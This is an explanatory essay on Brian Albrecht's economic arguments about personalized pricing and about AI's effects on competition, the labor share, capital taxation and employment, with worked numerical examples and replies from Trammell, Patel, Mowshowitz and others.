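In a related working paper, Albrecht, Thomas Phelan and Nick Pretnar suggest that differences in markups between products may do less harm once a model includes how people spend their time, since people need time to enjoy what they buy. Economists usually regard such differences as wasteful because people buy too little of whatever has the higher markup.

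### Personalized pricing

In September 2025, more than 40 volunteers chose the same brand of eggs from the same shop on the grocery app Instacart. Some saw a price of $3.99 and others $4.79. The Groundwork Collaborative, the advocacy group that organised the test, called on the FTC to act against price discrimination, the practice of charging people different prices based on how much they are willing to pay. Many people feared personalized pricing, in which a company uses data about individual customers to set these prices.

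Albrecht (2025) replied in *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination* that the group had found no evidence of it. Instacart said that it varied prices at random, which companies often do to learn how much sales fall when a price rises. He listed other innocent reasons for prices to vary. Uber charges more when many people want a ride, and a shop may vary its prices unpredictably so that competitors can't always undercut it.

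He then argued that shoppers would prefer random prices to a stable price with the same average. Suppose a shopper buys $10 - p$ units at a price of $p$ dollars. The shopper's gain, measured as the value of the goods minus what they cost, is

$$\frac{(10-p)^2}{2}.$$

At a steady $5, the shopper gains $12.50. If the price is $4 half the time and $6 the other half, the average gain is $13, because the shopper buys more when the price is low.

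The result depends on keeping the average price the same. If the goods cost nothing to supply, the seller earns $24 at either $4 or $6, so a steady $4 would yield the same profit and the shopper would gain $18. Tekdir (2026), in *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers*, holds profit constant in this way for two competing sellers and finds that random prices leave consumers worse off than a single price. Albrecht called his example "silly". Neither comparison predicts what Instacart would charge if it had to stop experimenting.

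His defence of price discrimination itself is more important. A seller with market power that must charge everyone the same price often sets it high and loses customers who would have paid more than the product costs to supply. It can sell more by offering those customers a discount. Suppose a product costs $20, ten people would pay $100 for it and ten others would pay $50. The seller makes $800 in profit at $100 and $600 at $50, so it charges $100 and ten people go without. Personalized pricing lets it also sell to those ten at $50, and nobody pays more than before.

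But if only five people would pay $100, the seller makes $400 at that price and $450 at $50, so everyone pays $50. Personalized pricing now lets it charge those five people $100 while keeping the other ten customers. Its profit rises by $250, all of it from the five, and nobody new gets the product. Personalized pricing can therefore pay even if no price falls. If $h$ people would pay $100, a single-price seller chooses $100 only when

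$$80h > 30(h+10), \quad\text{or}\quad h > 6.$$

Even with ten high-value buyers, the new customers pay exactly what the product is worth to them, so the seller keeps the whole gain. Albrecht acknowledges this worry and answers that competition can pass the gain on to consumers, because companies compete for price-sensitive customers. CCIA, a technology trade group, cites several economic models in which targeted discounts start a price war that benefits shoppers.

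Competition does not always have that effect. In a model by Mark Armstrong and John Vickers, which Tekdir builds on, some shoppers compare two companies' offers and others buy from one of them out of habit. When the companies can tell these shoppers apart, they charge those who compare a price equal to cost and the others the monopoly price. Consumers as a group lose if the two companies are similar, but usually gain if one has many more habitual customers than the other. Albrecht accepts that the effect varies and that the evidence is mixed. This is a good argument against a blanket ban, but a weak defence of any particular company.

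Several states acted anyway in 2026. Maryland passed the first ban on personalized pricing in a business sector, which since October has barred grocery shops and food delivery services from using personal data to charge particular customers more, according to BCLP's *Maryland Gets Crabby With Surveillance Pricing*. Connecticut's legislature sent the governor a bill covering all retailers, according to MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way*. New Jersey banned the practice for groceries, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). Colorado's governor vetoed a bill that also covered wages, according to Inside Privacy's *Dynamic Pricing*.

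Albrecht's usual test, whether consumers end up with more for their money, leaves out fairness, which is one reason for such laws. The Capitol Forum's *How to Actually Ban Surveillance Pricing* cites a poll in which 72 percent of voters said they would accept smaller discounts on average if everyone paid the same price. Albrecht told The Hub that courts cannot apply fairness coherently, but a legislature can still decide that equal prices are worth some lost discounts.

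The state bills usually prohibit using personal data to raise prices but exempt loyalty programmes and widely available discounts, according to MultiState. The distinction is hard to enforce because a regulator would have to know what the seller would have charged if everyone had paid the same price. In the example with five high-value buyers, the seller could raise its list price from $50 to $100 and give the other ten buyers a $50 loyalty discount. With ten high-value buyers, the same list price and discount would bring in ten new customers.

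## Price theory applied to AI, 2025 and 2026

Albrecht's first argument about AI grew out of his work on competition policy. In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a model that seemed to rival those of two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though DeepSeek had reportedly spent only $5 million on computing. In *DeepSeek Shows There's No AI Monopoly*, a February article in City Journal, Albrecht argued that AI could hardly have an entrenched monopoly if a newcomer could do this.

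Lina Khan, who had just stepped down as FTC chair, thought DeepSeek showed the danger of letting a few American companies dominate. She had also said that enforcers should be "especially vigilant" when technology is changing quickly. Albrecht answered that this is when regulators are least able to predict competition. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published an analysis that was closer to Khan's view and called for protecting competitive opportunities instead of helping large companies grow.

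DeepSeek was weaker evidence than Albrecht suggested. ICLE's *3 policy lessons from the DeepSeek panic* cited estimates that DeepSeek's total spending exceeded $1 billion. DeepSeek was also a Chinese company, so its success is little evidence of whether American incumbents could buy or block a domestic rival.

Albrecht also expected efficient models to weaken Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, because developers would need less of its hardware. But people use more AI when it is cheaper, and efficiency has not reduced overall demand for chips. Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024.

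### Could workers' share of income fall to zero?

In January 2026, Albrecht turned to the labor share, the fraction of an economy's income paid to workers. The economist Thomas Piketty had argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become more concentrated as the rich accumulate capital, meaning machines, buildings and other productive assets. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that Piketty was wrong about the past but probably right about the future. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so accumulating capital has usually lowered its return and raised wages. Robots that can use the hammers remove that limit. Trammell and Patel expected the labor share to approach zero, and called a global, progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality.

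Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, began his reply with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with capital:

$$\sigma = \frac{\text{percentage change in } K/L}{\text{percentage change in } w/r}.$$

Here $K/L$ is capital per worker and $w/r$ is the wage relative to the cost of renting capital. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to equipment costs and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, $\sigma$ is 2. Adding 20 percent more capital per worker then lowers its relative return by only about 10 percent, so capital owners' share of income grows. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the relative return falls by a larger percentage than capital per worker rises, and the owners' share shrinks. Most estimates are below 1. Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will change this, but he points out that capital's share could rise from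 30 to 70 percent and then stop.

Albrecht sees two ways the labor share could fall to zero. Capital could become a perfect substitute for labor, or it could keep growing. In the first case, he says, a robot only 1 percent cheaper than a person takes all the work and labor becomes worthless. This leaves out the price adjustment he usually insists on, because a worker who accepts 1 percent less is competitive again. In the standard model of perfect substitutes, output is $aK + bL$, so an extra worker always adds $b$, and the labor share reaches zero only if capital keeps growing.

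On that route, wages stay positive but capital grows without limit and its income dwarfs them. Investors must therefore always earn enough to keep adding machines. Albrecht supposes that they need 3 percent a year for waiting and that AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year, mostly because better models make it obsolete. The return on the next machine would have to exceed

$$0.30 + 0.03 = 0.33,$$

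or 33 percent, however many machines already exist. Fast progress makes it easier to replace workers, he argues, but it also raises this hurdle.

The hurdle is less of an obstacle than it looks, because machines become obsolete when new ones offer more for the money. Suppose a machine costs $100 today and an identical one will cost $75 next year. Its owner needs about $33 in rent to cover $3 for waiting, $5 for wear and $25 for the lost resale value. After ten years of such price cuts, an identical machine costs less than $6 and has to earn less than $2. The hurdle is still 33 percent, but the rent per machine can fall by 94 percent before investors stop buying. Albrecht's model leaves this out because it assumes a dollar of saving always buys the same amount of capital. Trammell and Patel also expected faster depreciation, but they thought returns in an automated economy would be many times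 higher than 5 percent, and one of their examples used 100 percent.

### Who would pay a capital tax

Albrecht's case against the tax doesn't depend on the hurdle. If savers insist on 4 percent after tax, a 20 percent tax means investments must earn 5 percent before tax. Savers spend their money instead of financing anything that earns less, so the economy has fewer machines and lower wages. A worldwide tax would stop capital from moving abroad but would not make people save. He adds that the easier it is to replace workers, the more a tax reduces capital. The conditions that would make capital grow explosively would therefore also shift the tax onto workers.

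But this counts only wages, and the government also has the revenue to spend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objected that transfers can raise what workers consume. Suppose the tax in the example eventually reduces capital from $100,000 per worker to $80,000, with straight-line demand for capital. Annual wages fall by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100{,}000 + 80{,}000) \times 0.01 = 900$$

dollars per worker, while the tax raises $800. If workers receive all of it, they lose $100 instead of $900. In the first year, before the capital stock has shrunk, the tax also raises $800 and wages have hardly moved, so workers gain. Albrecht is right about the long run in his own model, but the loss is much smaller than wages alone suggest.

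Albrecht's argument fails closer to the endpoint that Trammell and Patel describe. If workers receive only 1 percent of income, a tax that raises 5 percent of income can pay them five times their wages. The tax would slow growth, as Trammell and Patel had conceded. They wrote that it would be much more inefficient than it is today, but worth having for anyone who wants to limit inequality. In an addition dated 3 January, five days before Albrecht's reply, they noted that a flat consumption tax would not discourage saving but would still let ownership of capital become completely concentrated.

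Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat taxing autonomous AI systems as a harvesting problem, in which taking more now leaves less to grow. In their analysis, the best tax rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. This frames the choice better than asking only what happens to wages.

### The 2028 crisis scenario

In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI replaces white-collar workers, mortgages and private loans go bad, and unemployment reaches 10 percent by 2028. Stocks fell that week, and Albrecht blamed the post. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), Albrecht objected first to "Ghost GDP", Citrini's term for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy.

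Every dollar of output is also a dollar of somebody's income. If the labor share falls from 56 to 46 percent, those ten points go to the owners of capital, who spend the money or save it. Their savings can pay for investment such as data centres. Citrini's scenario is therefore inconsistent, because output rises while every kind of spending falls.

This rules out Ghost GDP but not a recession, because the accounts still balance when spending, output and income all fall together. Albrecht also argues that falling prices limit a downturn, since cheaper services attract more buyers. He concedes that panics sometimes overwhelm this effect, but says Citrini never explained why this one would. One possible reason is the loan defaults in the scenario. Mortgage payments don't shrink when borrowers' wages do, so falling wages can make a credit crisis worse.

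He also accused Citrini of generalising from a few software companies to an economy with 160 million workers. A hospital, for example, cannot replace its nurses in a mid-year budget review. When a software company loses revenue, its customers save that amount.

Albrecht used comparative advantage to explain what displaced workers would do. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers do. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at in-person care. AI gives up ten human hours' worth of coding to provide as much care as a person does in an hour. The person gives up only one hour of coding, so people should do the caring even though AI is better at both jobs.

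The example shows who should do the work but not what the work pays. In an hour, the AI provides as much care as a person does in ten. If anyone can rent it for $100 an hour, a care worker who competes with it can charge at most $10 an hour. If the rent falls to $1, the limit is 10 cents. Comparative advantage sets no floor under wages, which will fall unless AI remains scarce or people will pay extra for a human.

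Albrecht called it a "mathematical necessity" that humans have a comparative advantage in something. That isn't true if AI is exactly 100 times better at every task, because then both give up the same amount of coding for each unit of care. Such uniform superiority is unlikely, but comparative advantage can also give the wrong answer in ordinary firms. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps and shows that this can happen when AI performs several in a row, because handing a middle step back to a person may cost more than the person's skill is worth.

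### "You are not a horse"

In *You are not a horse*, published in May 2026, Albrecht asks what would have to happen for AI to replace human workers as tractors replaced horses. The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, but by 1960, after tractors had spread, only about 3 million farm horses and mules remained. The essay draws on a working paper that ICLE's *Why humans are probably not headed for the glue factory* describes as mostly basic accounting. Albrecht defines the horse outcome strictly, as an economy in which no spending pays for human work at any point in the supply chain.

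Cheaper AI has two opposing effects on employment. Through the substitution effect, firms use AI in place of workers. Through the scale effect, lower costs reduce prices, customers buy more, and firms need more of everything, including workers. In the textbook version for a single industry,

$$\frac{\%\Delta L}{\%\Delta p_A} = s_A(\sigma - \eta),$$

where $L$ is employment, $p_A$ is the price of AI, $s_A$ is AI's share of costs, $\sigma$ is now the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers, and $\eta$ is how strongly customers respond to the product's price. Suppose AI accounts for 20 percent of costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper. If $\sigma$ is 2 and $\eta$ is 0.5, employment falls by 3 percent. With the two numbers reversed, it rises by 3 percent.

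Even if AI replaces workers in one industry, customers can spend the money they save elsewhere. Someone who pays less for tax preparation might hire a running coach. Albrecht calls this money the "saved dollar" and argues that it has tended to flow towards human work. Americans spent most of their money on goods in 1929 and now spend about two-thirds of it on services, where workers receive more of each dollar. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes over 75 percent of such shifts to rising incomes rather than changing prices. He also cites an experiment in which exclusivity added 44 percent to the value of human-made art but only 21 percent to that of AI-made art.

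His evidence from software is less persuasive. Workers receive 67 percent of the value added in the industries that use the most software and 55 percent in those that use the least. But industries with many highly paid professionals may buy more software, so the comparison doesn't show that automation raised pay.

Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, had already given the best answer to the saved dollar in March. He starts with a case for human work, in which the well-being a person gets from machine-made goods $K$ and human services $L$ is

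$$u = 10(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L}).$$

Machine-made goods matter more here, but people eventually have enough of them. With $L$ fixed at 1, the share of spending on human services rises from about 9 percent when $K$ is 1 to 52 percent when $K$ is 5 and 99 percent when $K$ is 10.

Trammell doubts that this will happen, because inventors keep creating new things to want. A Mongolian economist in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything on songs, but new goods such as cars and smartphones came along. Original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent as other drinks appeared, even though its maker could limit the supply. Human services also take time, and spending an hour at a concert means giving up more as the machine-made alternatives improve. Trammell cites a study by Joachim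 Hubmer which found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods, yet the labor share fell as the country grew richer because new technology kept creating uses for capital.

Albrecht takes this seriously but replies that AI would have to draw spending away from every kind of human work at once. Suppose AI takes over 85 percent of the economy and human labor makes up at least 30 percent of the cost of the rest. The labor share is then at least

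$$0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.045.$$

He calls this the lowest possible bound, but he assumed both numbers. With 5 percent and 10 percent instead, the result is 0.5 percent. Even if labor's share fell from 60 percent to 4.5 percent, output would have to grow about 13-fold to keep workers' total pay from falling, which would take about 88 years at 3 percent annual growth or 27 years at 10 percent.

Trammell had written that a labor share that stayed below 5 percent would do little to ease his concerns about inherited wealth and concentrated influence. He also thinks wages could rise in absolute terms while the share falls. Albrecht's bound therefore counters the claim that workers will become obsolete as horses did, but it doesn't resolve Trammell's main worry.

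### The labor share and the length of the transition

In a podcast interview with Eric Seufert, *AI's impact on the labor market*, Albrecht said that the labor share had "remained basically the same for centuries". Trammell and Patel agree that it has been roughly stable, but put capital's share in developed countries at between 20 and 40 percent, a range wide enough to allow large movements. Fortune (2026) later reported that the American labor share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the government began counting in 1947.

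That figure contradicts a claim of strict stability, but it doesn't show that AI caused the decline. Fortune attributed the underlying productivity gains to older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. Haver Analytics argues that the calculation should exclude indirect taxes such as customs duties, which have surged and go to neither workers nor owners. With that correction, it finds no decline since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Albrecht told Seufert that the employment data were messy and that economists might need years to separate AI's effects from other trends. In the horse essay, he had suggested that the labor share might already be falling while demand for workers still grew.

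Albrecht thinks AI will probably take a long time to replace workers and that "standard economic principles apply" in the meantime, according to a New Yorker passage reprinted in ICLE's *Brian Albrecht Quoted in The New Yorker*. In his reply to Trammell and Patel, he asked readers to grant him two decades before the labor share could reach zero. His reasons are mostly about organisations. For example, a chatbot can appear overnight, but a hospital needs time to work out who is liable for the chatbot's mistakes.

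Patel's own timeline has since become much shorter. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. By contrast, Pethokoukis (2026), in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*, cites a spring 2026 poll in which about 80 percent of economists, and a similar share of AI experts, thought the world would look much the same at the end of 2030 as it did in 2026.

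Patel predicts what AI will be able to do, while Albrecht predicts how soon it will replace workers throughout the economy, so both could be right for some years. But AI that matched every expert could also help design robots and reorganise firms. That would remove some of the delays Albrecht relies on, so two decades looks more like an assumption than a cautious estimate.

Albrecht told Seufert that support for displaced workers during the transition might be too weak. He was more critical of proposals to tax or ban data centres and computing power, saying they would discourage progress.

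None of these pieces takes a position on AI safety or catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz objected that the whole debate over capital assumes people will stay in control of AI and keep their property. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Albrecht said he had responded to only "one tiny part" of Trammell and Patel's essay and had no good intuition about the world in 1,000 years.
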